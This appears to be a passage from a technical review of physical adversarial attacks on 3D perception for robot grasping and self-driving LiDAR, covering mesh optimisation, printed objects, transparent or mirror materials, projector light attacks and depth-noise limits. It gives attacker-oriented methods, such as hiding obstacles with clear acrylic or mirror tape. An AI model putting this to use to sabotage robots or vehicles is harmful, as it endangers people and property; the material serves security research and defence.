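Taller clutter can hide a graspable side completely. At the same angle, a carton 120 mm tall hides everything lower than 60 mm within (120 − 60) × tan 30°, or about 35 mm, behind it. If a box 60 mm tall stands 20 mm behind the carton, the camera sees neither its near side nor the first 15 mm of its top. A finger may fit into the 20 mm gap, but no point in the cloud shows the gap. An attacker can create this occlusion by positioning an ordinary carton, without fabricating anything.

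### Searching over shapes instead of points

An attacker can build these limits into the search by representing the object as a mesh, a surface made of triangles, and moving its vertices instead of the points. A simulated camera casts rays at the mesh, the detector processes the resulting cloud, and the attacker changes the vertices to reduce the loss. The aim is to find the mesh M that minimises

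average over t of L(Λ(W(M, t))) + λ · roughness(M),

where W(M, t) is the scene with the object in position and orientation t, Λ is the camera, and L is the attacker's loss on the detector's output. The roughness term discourages spikes that would be hard to make.

The ray through pixel (u, v) has direction r = ((u − cx)/f, (v − cy)/f, 1) and meets a triangle with vertex a and normal n at depth (n·a)/(n·r). This depth changes smoothly as the vertices move, so gradients can pass from a recorded point back to the mesh. If a ray hits a triangle midway between two vertices and one of them moves 2 mm towards the camera, the point moves about 1 mm. With vertices 10 mm apart and pixels 1 mm apart, each vertex affects roughly 260 points, so neighbouring points can no longer move independently.

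The formula holds only while the ray keeps hitting the same triangle. If a ray misses a post by 1 mm, the gradient doesn't show that a slightly thicker post would block it. Gradients therefore work better for shaping relief than for placing protrusions or clutter.

For those cases, the attacker can use a method that only needs the loss. *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2017) estimated each derivative by changing one scene parameter slightly in both directions and comparing the results. This is slow for a mesh. A mesh with 162 vertices has 486 coordinates, so one full gradient takes 972 runs. At 0.1 seconds per run, that is about 97 seconds, or 2.7 hours if the attacker averages over 100 random draws of the detector's input points.

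Zeng and colleagues also measured how much harder an attack becomes when it must change the scene instead of the pixels. They used colour images, not depth. Changing pixels directly always fooled the image classifier AlexNet, while changing surface normals succeeded in 89% of cases and needed nearly twice the average pixel change. Changing the lighting succeeded in 30% of cases and changing the material in 19%. The 89% is probably higher than a real object could achieve, because the attack could set the normal separately at each pixel, without checking that any solid shape had those normals.

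### Sticks, sinks and printed objects

Early shape attacks still edited point clouds, but were meant to make the result look like one connected object. *Adversarial shape perturbations on 3D point clouds* describes two such methods. The first, called adversarial sticks, moves 100 influential points away from the object and connects each one to the nearest part of the surface with a line of points. Each stick can extend up to half the object's radius along each axis, or 30 mm on a mug that fits in a sphere of 60 mm radius. The attack fooled PointNet in 93.8% of cases and PointNet++ in 85.4%.

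A depth camera would record these sticks differently. The attack spreads points along the full length of every stick, but a stick that points straight at the camera shows only its tip. A stick much thinner than 1 mm could fall between two rays at 0.6 m from the camera, and a thicker one would hide part of the surface behind it.

The second method, adversarial sinks, pulls whole regions of the surface towards 30 movable points called sinks. A point x moves to

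x + tanh(Σⱼ (sⱼ − x) · exp(−‖s⁰ⱼ − x‖²/μ²)),

where s⁰ⱼ is the starting position of sink j, sⱼ is its current position, and μ sets how quickly the pull weakens with distance. Suppose μ is 10 mm and a sink starts on the surface and then rises 10 mm. A point that lies 10 mm to the side feels 37% of the pull, so it moves about 3.7 mm outwards and 3.7 mm sideways. On a surface facing the camera, only the outward part would survive a new scan, because the camera samples the new bump on its own grid. Sinks fooled PointNet, PointNet++ and DGCNN in at least 99.8% of cases, but these tests never resampled the deformed surface with a simulated camera.

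Tsai, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Adversarial Objects against Deep Learning Models*, did turn their altered clouds into solid objects. Their attack on PointNet++ keeps neighbouring points close together, discards any movement into the object, and uses a different random subset of the points at each step. Software then fits a closed surface to the altered points. Averaged over six classes of object, the share of attacks that caused some misclassification was:

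| Points given to the classifier | Network with 1,024 input points | Network with 2,048 input points |
|---|---|---|
| The altered points themselves | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Points on the new surface closest to the altered ones | 95.3% | 82.0% |
| Random points on the new surface | 50.2% | 30.8% |

The last row is the most relevant to a robot, because a camera won't necessarily sample the points the attack relies on. Much of the attack's success evidently came from where the points lay on the surface rather than from the surface's shape. The results also varied widely by class. With random points and the smaller network, the attack succeeded for 92.5% of bottles but only 15.6% of monitors.

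Tsai and colleagues then printed ten objects and rescanned them, and seven still fooled the classifier. With so few objects, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 35% to 93%. The attack mostly failed on complex objects and on those with inner surfaces, such as cups and bowls, which the scanner recorded poorly. The desktop scanner produced a mesh of the object, whereas a grasping robot may have only one view. A cup's inner wall also matters more in grasping than in classification, because a gripper may hold the cup by its rim.

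### Objects on cars

Mesh attacks are most developed against LiDAR, the laser scanner on many self-driving cars. *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) reports an experiment in which researchers optimised an object's shape over many positions and orientations, printed it, and drove a car with a LiDAR past it. Baidu's Apollo software did not detect the object in any of the 36 frames. It also missed a plain box in 6 of 18 frames, and frames from one drive are not independent trials.

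Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, tried to hide a car by putting an object on its roof. They started from a sphere with 162 vertices and let each vertex move within 0.7 m of the centre horizontally and 0.5 m vertically. They optimised a single shape over thousands of cars, using a loss that lowered the confidence of every predicted box that overlapped the car. Some detectors block gradients, so they also used a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best of 16 meshes and replaces the rest with mixtures and random variations. The genetic algorithm did about as well as the gradient-based method on a detector that allowed both.

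Tu and colleagues' attack hid 77.3% of cars from the PIXOR detector and 57.5% from PointPillars, but only 32.3% from PointRCNN. Shapes that resembled ordinary cargo also worked. A couch on the roof hid 23.3% of cars from PIXOR, and moving its vertices by at most 30 mm raised this to 68.6%. All these results come from simulations that added the object's points without deleting the ones behind it. This omission matters little for a rooftop, which often has only distant background behind it, but on a table it would leave points visible through a solid object.

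In *A New Adversarial Perspective for LiDAR-Based 3D Object Detection*, a 2025 conference paper, Zheng, Liu and colleagues enforced the rule of one point per ray. They added simulated mist or smoke around a car, converted the point cloud to a depth image, kept only the nearest point at each pixel, and converted the image back to a point cloud. The attack's success rates ranged from 76% to 95% across 12 combinations of detector and dataset. The same steps would work for clutter on a table.

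A re-examination of rooftop attacks shows why such tests need an ordinary object as a control. In *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared a plain sphere, the 2020 attack and their own version on five detectors. They measured the relative fall in average precision, so their percentages are not comparable with the share of cars hidden. Measured in bird's-eye view, PointPillars' precision fell by 7.1% with the sphere, 12.2% with the 2020 attack and 23.6% with the new attack. Against PV-RCNN, the sphere lowered precision more (6.5%) than the 2020 attack's optimised shape (2.3%). On simulated driving scans, the sphere did more damage than any optimised shape against two of the five detectors. Cheng and colleagues also printed one object and tested it on a small car with a real LiDAR. They report that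 the attack transferred, but give no success rate.

### Ordinary objects in indoor scans

*Seeing is Not Believing* (Liu and Hu, CVPR 2025) describes an attack on indoor scenes, which are closer to a robot's surroundings. It targets networks that find an object in a 3D scan from a written description, such as "a red chair in the middle of the room". Liu and Hu placed a scanned everyday object on the flat surface nearest the target and adjusted its points so that the network would select the added object instead. The attack uses only the network's final answer. In each of 50 rounds, it tries 100 small random changes and moves in the directions that most often produced the wrong answer. The same altered object then has to work in scenes it was not optimised for.

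For descriptions that matched only one object of its kind, the accuracy of EDA, the best of the seven networks, fell from 85.8% to 20.6%. The main results don't include a test with the same object unaltered, so they don't show how much of the drop came from the alterations and how much from the extra object. The largest point shifts were small, about 1 to 3 mm if the distances are in metres. The attack added the object's points directly to the scan, and nobody fabricated the object. On a robot, the attack would be a redirection attack.

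### Why LiDAR results may not carry over to a tabletop

Objects have far fewer points in these LiDAR studies than in a depth image used for grasping. The LiDAR's scan lines are about 0.4 degrees apart, or 140 mm at a distance of 20 m, so a rooftop object one metre tall crosses about seven of them. Some cars in the tests had barely more than ten points, so the added object could easily supply most of what the detector saw. In a depth image with 1 mm between pixels, a mug with 50 cm² of visible surface has about 5,000 points, and a small bump changes only a few percent of them.

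The car detector PointRCNN uses PointNet++ on raw points, as the GraspNet-1Billion baseline does, and proposes a box at every point. The attack on it almost never worked on cars close to the sensor, which have many points, but worked much better on distant cars. Tu and colleagues suggest that a nearby car produces too many proposals for the attack to suppress them all. A grasp detector with hundreds of good grasps per object may be hard to attack for the same reason, although this is an inference from one car detector.

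Driving datasets rarely include cars with large objects on the roof, but grasp detectors learn from cluttered scenes full of oddly shaped objects, so an extra lump is less unusual for them. In proportion, an object 1.4 m across on a 4 m car corresponds to a 28 mm lump on an 80 mm mug. That lump could block a gripper finger, whereas the rooftop object doesn't get in the way of anything.

### A misled detector or a harder object

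Changing an object's shape can change which grasps are correct. In car detection, by contrast, a car with a couch on its roof is still a car, so a detector that misses it has made an error. AdvGrasp's deformations actually weakened the chosen grasps on average, while a small sphere that touches neither the object nor the gripper can only mislead the detector.

Most physical changes would both make the object harder to hold and cause the detector to miss available grasps. An experimenter can separate these effects by also testing a planner that knows the exact shape of everything in the scene. Suppose this planner succeeds in 95% of trials with the original object and 90% with the altered one, while the detector falls from 85% to 50%. Of the detector's drop of 35 percentage points, about 5 are due to the object being harder to hold, and the other 30 are due to the detector failing to find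 grasps that were still available.

By this test, the carton that hides a box's near side does not make the box harder to hold if a finger fits into the gap between them. The planner would use that gap, but the detector cannot observe it. A rigid post in a finger's path does make the box harder to hold, because the planner cannot use that grasp either.

The material of a protrusion can also matter. *Adversarial shape perturbations on 3D point clouds* suggests making added features from flimsy, cheap materials. A paper fin beside a box would look as solid in the point cloud as a metal one, so a collision filter might reject every grasp that touches it, even though a real finger would push the paper aside and grasp the box.

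## Surface materials and light that corrupt depth readings

A depth camera measures distance correctly only if enough light returns from a surface by a direct path. Glass, polished metal, black rubber and strong lamps can all interfere with this, so points can vanish or move even though no object has changed shape.

*ClearGrasp* (Sajjan, Moore et al., 2019) distinguishes missing depth from wrong depth on transparent objects. Missing depth often comes from specular highlights, the mirror-like reflections of a light source. Wrong depth arises when light passes through the object and reflects off whatever is behind it. For example, the rim of a clear cup on a table may be 400 mm from the camera, but the camera reports 500 mm, the distance to the table. Wrong depth is harder to handle than missing depth because it looks like a valid measurement. The fully reconstructed depth had a mean error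 of 27 mm when the software first deleted all readings on transparent surfaces, compared with 44 mm when it kept them.

### What each surface does to each sensor

| Surface | Stereo with projected dots | Structured light | Time of flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent | Background reading, with dropouts at highlights | Background reading, with dropouts at highlights | Background reading slightly too far away, or a false surface in between |
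| Mirror-like | Dropout, or a false surface at the depth of a reflection | Dropout, or a false surface where the pattern arrives by a second bounce | Dropout, or a reading that includes the detour |
| Dark, matt | Dropout | Dropout | Dropout or a very noisy reading |
| Blank, matt | Usually correct, but a dropout if other light drowns out the dots | Usually correct | Usually correct |

The stereo entries for transparent and mirror-like surfaces have experimental support. The rest of the table mostly follows from how the sensors work.

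*Domain Randomization-Enhanced Depth Simulation and Restoration* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) simulates a RealSense D415 stereo camera by tracing its infrared dots through a scene. A polished surface can reflect the dots away from both image sensors, and a transparent one bends their path. The simulated matching software rejects a match if another is almost as good, or if searching from the right image to the left gives a different result. These checks turn many errors into missing depth readings, but they accept a wrong match that is clearly better than the alternatives and is the same in both search directions.

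Reflections can produce consistent errors. A polished ball forms an image of a distant lamp half a radius behind its surface. For a ball with a 30 mm radius, the camera may report a point 15 mm too far away if both image sensors record that image. A flat steel sheet that reflects a shelf 200 mm above it can produce points 200 mm below the sheet.

Glass and water delay the light that a time-of-flight camera uses to measure depth. Water has a refractive index of about 1.33, so 60 mm of it makes the table behind look 20 mm too far away. One pixel may also receive light from two surfaces. If 20% of the light comes from a clear bottle at 450 mm and 80% from a table at 500 mm, the camera reports about 490 mm, where there is no surface.

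Dark surfaces that absorb infrared return too little light for a reliable measurement, but some materials that look black to a person reflect infrared well. Blank surfaces are mainly a problem for stereo cameras without a projector, although texture can help even when the camera has a projector. Sajjan and colleagues, who used RealSense cameras, report that a rough stone-textured paint gave much better depth than a flat colour.

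A repeating texture can also cause stereo errors. In the earlier stereo example, a surface at 500 mm has a disparity of 60 pixels. If the surface has stripes that repeat every 5 pixels and the software matches a stripe with its neighbour, the disparity becomes 65 pixels and the surface appears at 462 mm. The uniqueness check would often reject this match, and the projected dots help prevent it.

### Grasping glass and polished metal

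The evidence on grasping comes from research on depth restoration, in which a network corrects the depth image using the colour image. None of these researchers was studying attacks, but some tested the same robot with and without restoration, which shows how much the corrupted readings affect grasping.

Sajjan and colleagues tested top-down grasps, with both a suction cup and a parallel-jaw gripper, on piles of three to five transparent objects. For each gripper and each kind of depth, they trained a grasp network on 500 attempts and tested it on 50 more. The networks given unrestored depth were therefore also trained on corrupted data.

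In *TransCG*, Fang, Fang and colleagues (2022) fed restored depth to a 6-DoF detector, the GraspNet-1Billion baseline. Their robot cleared eight or fewer transparent objects in each of five runs, but they did not test it with raw depth. Dai and colleagues compared raw and restored depth using the same detector. In six rounds with four or five transparent or mirror-like objects on the table, their robot executed the top-ranked grasp until it had cleared the table or made ten attempts.

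| Experiment | Raw depth | Restored depth |
|---|---|---|
| Sajjan and colleagues, suction from above | 64% of 50 attempts | 86% of 50 attempts |
| Sajjan and colleagues, two fingers from above | 12% of 50 attempts | 72% of 50 attempts |
| *TransCG*, 6-DoF | Not tested | 37 objects in 46 attempts (80%) |
| Dai and colleagues, 6-DoF | 19 objects in 49 attempts (39%) | 25 objects in 26 attempts (96%) |

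The last row is the most relevant here. The robot could grasp nearly everything once the depth was restored, so most of the failures on raw depth came from bad data, not from objects that were impossible to hold. However, the attempts are not independent, since a robot can repeat the same bad grasp on the same object. The paper also gives a completion rate of 40% for raw depth, which doesn't match its counts. Even if all six rounds had five objects, removing 19 of 30 would be 63%.

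Performance dropped much less for suction than for two-finger grasping. This may be because a suction cup heading for the table behind a clear object might touch the object on the way down, whereas two fingers have to straddle it. Sajjan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Restored depth does not have to be very accurate for most grasps to work. On transparent areas of the *TransCG* test images, the restoration network was wrong by 12 mm on average, several times the 3 mm shifts in many of the examples above, and the robot still succeeded in 80% of attempts. But an attacker would pick the errors that do the most damage, so average errors are weak evidence of how small an attack could be.

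Removing points is also a poor model of how these materials corrupt depth readings. Dai and colleagues trained one restoration network on clean depth images with the objects cut out, and a second on simulated sensor errors. On real objects from unfamiliar categories, the first had a mean error of 53 mm and the second 17 mm.

*GAA-TSO* (2025) still passes its restored depth to the 2020 GraspNet-1Billion baseline, so its grasping results may not hold for newer detectors. *HDCNet* (2025), another restoration method, reports lower depth errors than earlier methods on the TransCG and ClearGrasp datasets, but lower depth error does not necessarily lead to more successful grasps.

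### What an attacker could take from this

These studies show that someone who controls an object's material can make a 6-DoF detector fail often, without accessing the robot or running any optimisation. Clear packaging may be enough. The *TransCG* dataset also includes objects with many tiny holes, because these produce inaccurate depth too.

The studies don't show what a small, deliberately placed patch would do. The robot tests used objects that were entirely transparent or shiny, a far larger change than adding a strip of reflective tape. The researchers also did not try to make the robot choose a particular bad grasp. The choice matters because a robot that drives a finger into an object it hasn't detected can break something, while one that repeatedly closes its fingers on air is only a nuisance.

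Surface materials probably help an attacker most in hiding an obstacle. A fingertip-sized piece of mirror tape might remove all of the roughly 40 points that an attacker has to delete to hide one. A clear acrylic block beside a box could work even better, because the camera would measure the table behind the block and the collision filter would treat the block's space as free. These predictions are based on how the sensor and filter work, and the grasping studies did not test them.

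Surface materials could also reproduce the effect of some attacks on classifiers. Zheng and colleagues fooled PointNet by deleting points that tended to form clusters, and a patch of material that corrupts depth readings can also remove neighbouring points together. The attacker would still need to find which region of the object matters to a grasp detector.

### Altered structured-light patterns

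Light gives an attacker finer control than materials, at least against some sensors. Li, Li and colleagues, in *Physical-World Optical Adversarial Attacks on 3D Face Recognition* (2023), attacked a scanner that projects a series of N striped patterns, each shifted by 1/N of a stripe period. If Iₙ is a camera pixel's brightness under pattern n, the scanner computes the phase

φ = arctan(Σ Iₙ sin(2πn/N) / Σ Iₙ cos(2πn/N)).

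The phase gives the position within a stripe, and additional patterns identify the stripe. Together they identify the projector column that lit the surface, which lets the scanner triangulate depth. With four patterns, brightness values of 100, 150, 100 and 50 give a phase of 90 degrees. A steady lamp that adds 30 to every value does not change the phase, so the measured point stays in place. Adding 100 to the first value alone changes the phase to 45 degrees, which shifts the apparent column by an eighth of a stripe. An outside attacker would therefore have to vary the extra light in step with the scanner.

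Li and colleagues avoided this problem in two ways. In one attack they altered the scanner's own patterns, which requires control of its projector. In the other they added light from a second projector, but they targeted a system that uses a neural network to compute depth from a single pattern.

They tested both attacks on ten people at about 1.5 m, using a scanner they had built. The face recognition network gave a wrong identity in 90% of cases and the identity the attacker wanted in 40%. If each person counts once, the 95% confidence intervals are about 55–100% and 12–74%. In simulation, the success rates averaged 95% and 47% across several point-cloud classifiers.

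Li and colleagues allow an adversarial point to move only in depth, and by no more than one stripe period, because the scanner might assign a larger shift to the wrong stripe. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey of ways to keep faces from being recognised, overstates the method's freedom by saying it can place adversarial points anywhere on the face.

The attack from a second projector would be harder in a grasping scene. Li and colleagues estimated how each part of the face reflects light so that they could predict how the added light would look to the camera. But a bin may hold cardboard, steel and clear plastic together, and the attacker may not know their arrangement in advance.

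### Lamps aimed at a stereo camera

Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *DoubleStar*, attacked stereo matching without access to the camera's images or software. They aimed two projectors at a stereo camera so that a different one looked brighter in each image. The software may then match the two bright spots as if they were one object. If the projectors are a distance z from the camera and d apart, and the camera's image sensors are b apart, the false object appears at depth

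z′ = bz/(b + d).

With b = 50 mm, d = 1 m and z = 5 m, the false object would be only 238 mm from the camera. The researchers also used lens flare, the faint spots that strong light produces inside a lens, because the software can match these spots too.

Outdoors, the attack created false depths on a commercial drone from up to 15 m away at night and 8 m during the day. It also worked on a ZED stereo camera and a RealSense D415, a model that Dai and colleagues used for grasping. For the drone, the paper reports ranges of false depths from three tries per setting, which makes it hard to state a success rate.

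Those ranges show that the researchers had little control over the depth. With the projectors 5 m away, one arrangement should have produced an obstacle at 1 m, but the drone reported 11 m at night and between 5 and 11 m by day. Another arrangement at the same distance gave anything from 0.5 to 16 m at night. This level of control may be enough to stop a drone, but an attack on a gripper with 15 mm of clearance on each side requires much greater precision. Even if the formula held exactly, a 1% error in the distance to the lamps would move a false point at 500 mm by 5 mm.

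Neural stereo matching does not necessarily prevent the attack. Zhou and colleagues ran three matching networks on images from real attacks, and the bright beams produced false depth in all of them, though one network, AANet, removed the lens-flare spots. They did not test FoundationStereo, the newer network that Murali and colleagues used.

Neither Li and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues tested a robot arm or a grasp detector. A robot's camera may also be harder to reach with light than a drone's. If it looks straight down into a bin, the attacker has to shine light up from the bin or reflect it off something inside. A camera on the robot's wrist moves between views, which would change the false depth.

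### How much control an attacker gets

Unlike adding an opaque object, changing an object's material mostly increases depth readings or removes them. A depth sensor measures the background through a clear block, and on a polished ball it measures a reflection that appears behind the surface. An attacker can therefore use materials to make a solid object look like free space.

Placing a false point at a chosen depth is much harder. An attacker could calculate where a flat mirror will put one, but if the mirror tilts by 1 degree, the reflected ray turns by 2 degrees and lands about 7 mm to the side after 200 mm. A highlight on a curved surface moves whenever the lamp, object or camera moves. If the robot merges several views, the false points may appear in a different place in each, while a transparent block can look like background in all of them.

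A false point anywhere inside the gripper model can trigger a strict collision filter, so an attack that relies on this may tolerate a position error of several millimetres. But the point has to be where the gripper will go, and most false points caused by surface materials lie behind the real surface. A concave mirror is an exception because it can form an image in front of itself. In a polished bowl with a radius of 60 mm, the image of a distant lamp would be about 30 mm above the bottom, and a stereo camera that measured it would report a point in empty space.

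## How depth sensor noise limits the precision of an attack

Even on a matt, well-lit surface, a depth camera's readings are off by a fraction of a millimetre to several millimetres. An attacker who reshapes an object can't control these errors, so a bump that works in simulation may look different each time the camera measures it. Noise limits a digital attacker less, because they edit the readings after the camera has made its errors. But an edit prepared in advance still has to work on a new frame, in which noise has slightly shifted the unedited points.

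### Kinds of depth error

| Error | What happens | Effect of averaging frames from a fixed camera |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal noise | The reading at one pixel varies from frame to frame | Shrinks |
| Spatially correlated noise | Neighbouring pixels err in the same direction, so a flat wall looks bumpy | Shrinks only if the bumps change between frames |
| Systematic bias | A calibration error makes a whole surface appear 2 mm too close | Remains |
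| Edge artefacts | Readings at an object's border jump between the object and the background | May produce a false point between the two |
| Quantisation | The camera rounds depth to fixed steps | Shrinks if temporal noise spreads the readings over several steps |

Researchers who simulate depth cameras classify the errors in slightly different ways. *Influence of Depth Camera Noise Models on Respiration Estimation* (2024) also includes radial noise, which increases from the centre of the image to its corners. The paper describes small movements around object borders as a major source of noise in stereo and time-of-flight images. Borders matter in grasping because the gripper's fingers descend beside them, and a thin protrusion is almost all border.

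Stereo cameras typically produce correlated noise because their software matches overlapping patches of pixels, so neighbouring patches share errors. The overlap also flattens narrow bumps and dents. If the software simply averaged depth over 5 by 5 pixels, a bump 3 mm high and 2 by 2 pixels across would appear only about 0.5 mm high.

### The error of a stereo camera

Because Z = fb/d, a small error in the disparity d changes the depth by fb/d² times that error. Substituting d = fb/Z gives

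σ_z = Z²σ_d/(fb),

where σ_d is the standard deviation of the disparity in pixels and σ_z is that of the depth. With f = 640 pixels, b = 50 mm and σ_d = 0.08 pixels, σ_z is about 0.6 mm at 0.5 m and 2.5 mm at 1 m. Doubling the distance quadruples the error, whereas the depth limit in Xie and colleagues' MAQP grows only linearly.

A σ_d of 0.08 pixels is fairly optimistic. On a plain white wall, it may be closer to 0.2 pixels, which would raise the depth error to 1.6 mm at 0.5 m and 6.3 mm at 1 m. Intel measures σ_d by fitting a plane to part of a depth image of a wall, taking the standard deviation of the readings from that plane, and converting it to pixels with the formula above. The result includes both temporal noise and fixed bumps in the depth image, which Intel calls the "egg carton effect".

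The focal length in pixels depends on the resolution. With a 90-degree field of view, f is 640 for an image 1,280 pixels wide and 424 for one 848 pixels wide. If σ_d stayed at 0.08 pixels, the lower resolution would increase the error at 1 m from 2.5 to 3.8 mm. Yet Grunnet-Jepsen, Sweetser and Woodfill recommend 848 by 480 for the D435 in *Best-Known-Methods for Tuning Intel® RealSense™ D400 Depth Cameras for Best Performance*. In a forum thread about the same formula, Jesus G. of Intel's customer support also said that the D435's error increases with resolution. So σ_d evidently varies between resolutions, and an attacker needs to know which resolution the robot uses.

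The formula also accounts for much of the difference between camera models. Intel's *BKM For Tuning D435 and D415 Cameras Webinar Rev3* lists a baseline of 50 mm for the D435 and 55 mm for the D415. The D415 also has a narrower field of view, about 65 degrees, which gives f ≈ 1,005 pixels in an image 1,280 pixels wide. With σ_d = 0.08 pixels, the D415's error at 1 m would be about 1.4 mm. This roughly fits the support reply to Amariuzz in *Depth vs Accuracy*, which says the D415 is twice as accurate over distance as the D435.

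Rounding and bias also grow with distance. One pixel of disparity corresponds to 7.8 mm of depth at 0.5 m and 31 mm at 1 m. If the camera records disparity in steps of 1/32 pixel, the depth steps at those distances are about 0.24 mm and 1 mm. Between whole pixels, the matching software tends to make errors that repeat in every frame. RealSense describes a camera setting, the A-factor, that makes depth three to five times more linear between whole disparities. An attacker who calibrated a shape on one camera might therefore get a different result on another camera of the same model with a different setting.

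### What researchers have measured

*Graph-Based Depth Denoising & Dequantization for Point Cloud Enhancement* (2021) fits a noise model to D435 readings of a cardboard box at distances from 615 to 1,525 mm. In the model, the standard deviation is a quadratic function of depth and the rounding steps widen with distance, in line with the stereo formula.

The first Kinect, a structured-light camera, also triangulates depth. In *Accuracy and Resolution of Kinect Depth Data for Indoor Mapping Applications*, Khoshelham and Oude Elberink (2012) found that the camera's random error rose from a few millimetres to about 40 mm at its maximum range. If that range is 5 m and the error grows with the square of distance, the error would be about 1.6 mm at 1 m.

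*Enhancement of 3D Camera Synthetic Training Data with Noise Models* (2024) compares the Kinect v1 with two later cameras. The Kinect v1 was the noisiest, followed by the Kinect v2 and then the MotionCam-3D. Noise clearly increased with distance for the Kinect v1 and MotionCam-3D, which use structured light, but changed much less for the Kinect v2, which uses time of flight. A better camera helps the robot but also records an attacker's relief more faithfully, so a shape that disappears in a Kinect v1 image might still appear in a MotionCam-3D image.

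Time-of-flight noise can depend on more than distance. *Noise Analysis and Modeling of the PMD Flexx2 Depth Camera* (2024) reports that noise increased with distance when the surface was tilted by at least 15 degrees, but behaved differently when the camera faced the surface directly. *Reliable iToF Depth Sensing via Sensor-Intrinsic Uncertainty Modeling and State-Space Restoration* (2026) estimates noise from 100 repeated captures per condition and finds that it falls as more light returns. An attacker could therefore make shallow relief easier to record by painting it with an infrared-reflective material.

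These studies use the word "noise" for different quantities. Repeated captures of one pixel measure temporal noise but miss any error that stays constant. The three-camera comparison smoothed the scans first and measured the remaining differences, partly because the paper target wasn't perfectly flat. This method leaves out broad distortions. Intel's plane fit includes both temporal noise and fixed bumps. An attacker who took the smallest published number would underestimate the error their shape has to tolerate.

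### Why fine changes disappear first

If a bump of height h covers N pixels with independent noise of standard deviation σ, the average of those pixels has a standard deviation of σ/√N. The bump's signal-to-noise ratio is therefore

SNR = h√N/σ.

A 1 mm bump over 100 pixels under 2.5 mm noise has a signal-to-noise ratio of 1 × √100 / 2.5 = 4. If errors are shared within blocks of 5 by 5 pixels, the 100 pixels supply only four independent samples, and the ratio falls to 0.8. If the bump's location is known, a test with its threshold at half the bump's height would have false positive and false negative rates of about 2% each in the first case and 34% each in the second. A bump that covers only four pixels has a ratio of 0.8 even when the pixel errors are independent.

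Unlike an ideal test of this kind, a grasp detector may respond to a few extreme points instead of the average, as max pooling does, or ignore a bump that is clearly visible in the data. The ratio measures how much information about the bump reaches the network, but does not predict whether the network will make a mistake.

Distance has a stronger effect on a real bump than on its noise alone. A square bump of width w covers (wf/Z)² pixels, so with independent noise

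SNR = hwf²b/(σ_dZ³).

For a bump 10 mm wide and 1 mm high, the ratio is about 20 at 0.5 m but only 2.6 at 1 m. Each doubling of the distance divides it by eight. An attacker who doesn't know where the camera will be has to design for the furthest likely position.

Noise also obscures surface tilt, which determines whether a grasp will slip. If noise is independent between pixels, fitting a plane to a 10 mm square patch gives a tilt error of about 1 degree at 0.5 m and 8 degrees at 1 m. Correlation within blocks of 5 by 5 pixels would raise the error at 0.5 m to about 5 degrees. With a friction coefficient of μ = 0.2, a grasp can tolerate only about 11 degrees of tilt before it slips. A fine attack on tilt would therefore be difficult at 1 m, because its effect would have to stand out from the errors already present in the detector's input for ordinary objects.

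*Adversarial shape perturbations on 3D point clouds* similarly predicts, but does not test, that scanners are more likely to record large, focused deformations than tiny shifts of every point. An attack that needs only one point in a particular place is an exception. A false point 20 mm above a table is eight standard deviations from the surface under 2.5 mm noise, so the noise would hardly affect whether a strict collision filter detects it. However, patch matching might miss an object narrow enough to produce only one point.

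### What averaging frames changes

If the noise is independent between frames, averaging n frames divides it by √n. Suppose a total error of 2.5 mm consists of 2 mm of temporal noise and a fixed pattern of 1.5 mm (the squares add, so 4 + 2.25 = 6.25). Averaging 16 frames reduces the temporal part to 0.5 mm, but the total is still about 1.6 mm, and more frames from the same position cannot bring it below 1.5 mm.

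Averaging depth frames, like merging camera views, dilutes a digital edit to a single frame but preserves a real bump. The bump even becomes easier to see as the noise falls.

Moving the camera can also reduce the fixed errors, because a surface point then falls on different pixels and at different distances. This doesn't remove a calibration error that affects every view in the same way, but a constant bias does little to hinder a physical attack. If a whole object appears 2 mm too close, a 3 mm bump on it still stands 3 mm above its surroundings.

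Noise also gives a persistent attacker several chances. If an attack works on 30% of frames and the robot captures five independent frames, the probability that the attack works at least once is 83%.

### Optimising for noise in advance

An attacker can prepare for these errors by simulating many scans. The usual method, expectation over transformation (EOT), minimises the average loss over random conditions. The search over meshes described earlier already averages over an object's positions. With depth noise and random sampling added, its objective becomes

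E[L(S(Λ(W(M, t)) + η))] + λ · roughness(M),

where η is simulated depth noise, S is the detector's random choice of points, and t now also includes the camera's viewpoint. In each draw, the attacker makes the noise grow with Z², blurs it so that neighbouring pixels share errors, and rounds the depths.

The resulting shape usually has to be larger to allow for scans in which noise lowers its measured height. Suppose a detector chooses a bad grasp whenever a patch appears at least 3 mm too high. A bump of exactly 3 mm then works about half the time. With 100 independent pixels and 2.5 mm noise, a 3.4 mm bump works 95% of the time. With only four independent samples, the bump has to be about 5.1 mm high.

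Miao, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Isometric 3D Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, measured a similar drawback on point-cloud classifiers. Their attack moves the vertices of a mesh and discourages spikes by penalising changes in Gaussian curvature, a measure of how a surface bends. They compared EOT, which uses random transformations, with MaxOT, which searches for the transformations that most weaken the attack. MaxOT uses earlier results to choose a promising starting rotation, follows the gradient to a rotation that weakens the attack further, and repeats this to collect several difficult cases. It then adjusts the shape so that the attack works on those cases.

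| Classifier | Without transformations | EOT, rotated objects | MaxOT, rotated objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 98.5% (0.0031) | 76.2% (0.0074) | 82.5% (0.0074) |
| PointNet++ | 99.6% (0.0040) | 74.3% (0.0094) | 84.1% (0.0094) |
| DGCNN | 84.2% (0.0032) | 65.7% (0.0068) | 72.4% (0.0067) |

The numbers in brackets are Chamfer distances, which more than doubled. If Miao and colleagues used the common squared form, points typically moved about 1.5 times as far. This estimate is rough because even two random samples of the same surface have a Chamfer distance above zero. The test varied the objects' rotation, not the camera's noise, so the increase in distance needed to survive a depth camera's noise could be different.

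### What survives printing and rescanning

Shape attacks need fairly large deformations even before a scanner is involved. *3D Adversarial Attacks Beyond Point Cloud* (2021) introduces Mesh Attack, which also moves mesh vertices, and tests several limits on how far each vertex may move. On a mug with a 60 mm bounding radius, a 1.2 mm limit would correspond to a 5.5% success rate against PointNet, rising to 23.8% at 2.4 mm, 54.4% at 3.6 mm and 74.1% at 4.8 mm. Xiang and colleagues needed a root-mean-square shift of only about 0.6 mm when they could edit points freely.

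Three groups attacked PointNet and then printed and scanned some of the resulting objects:

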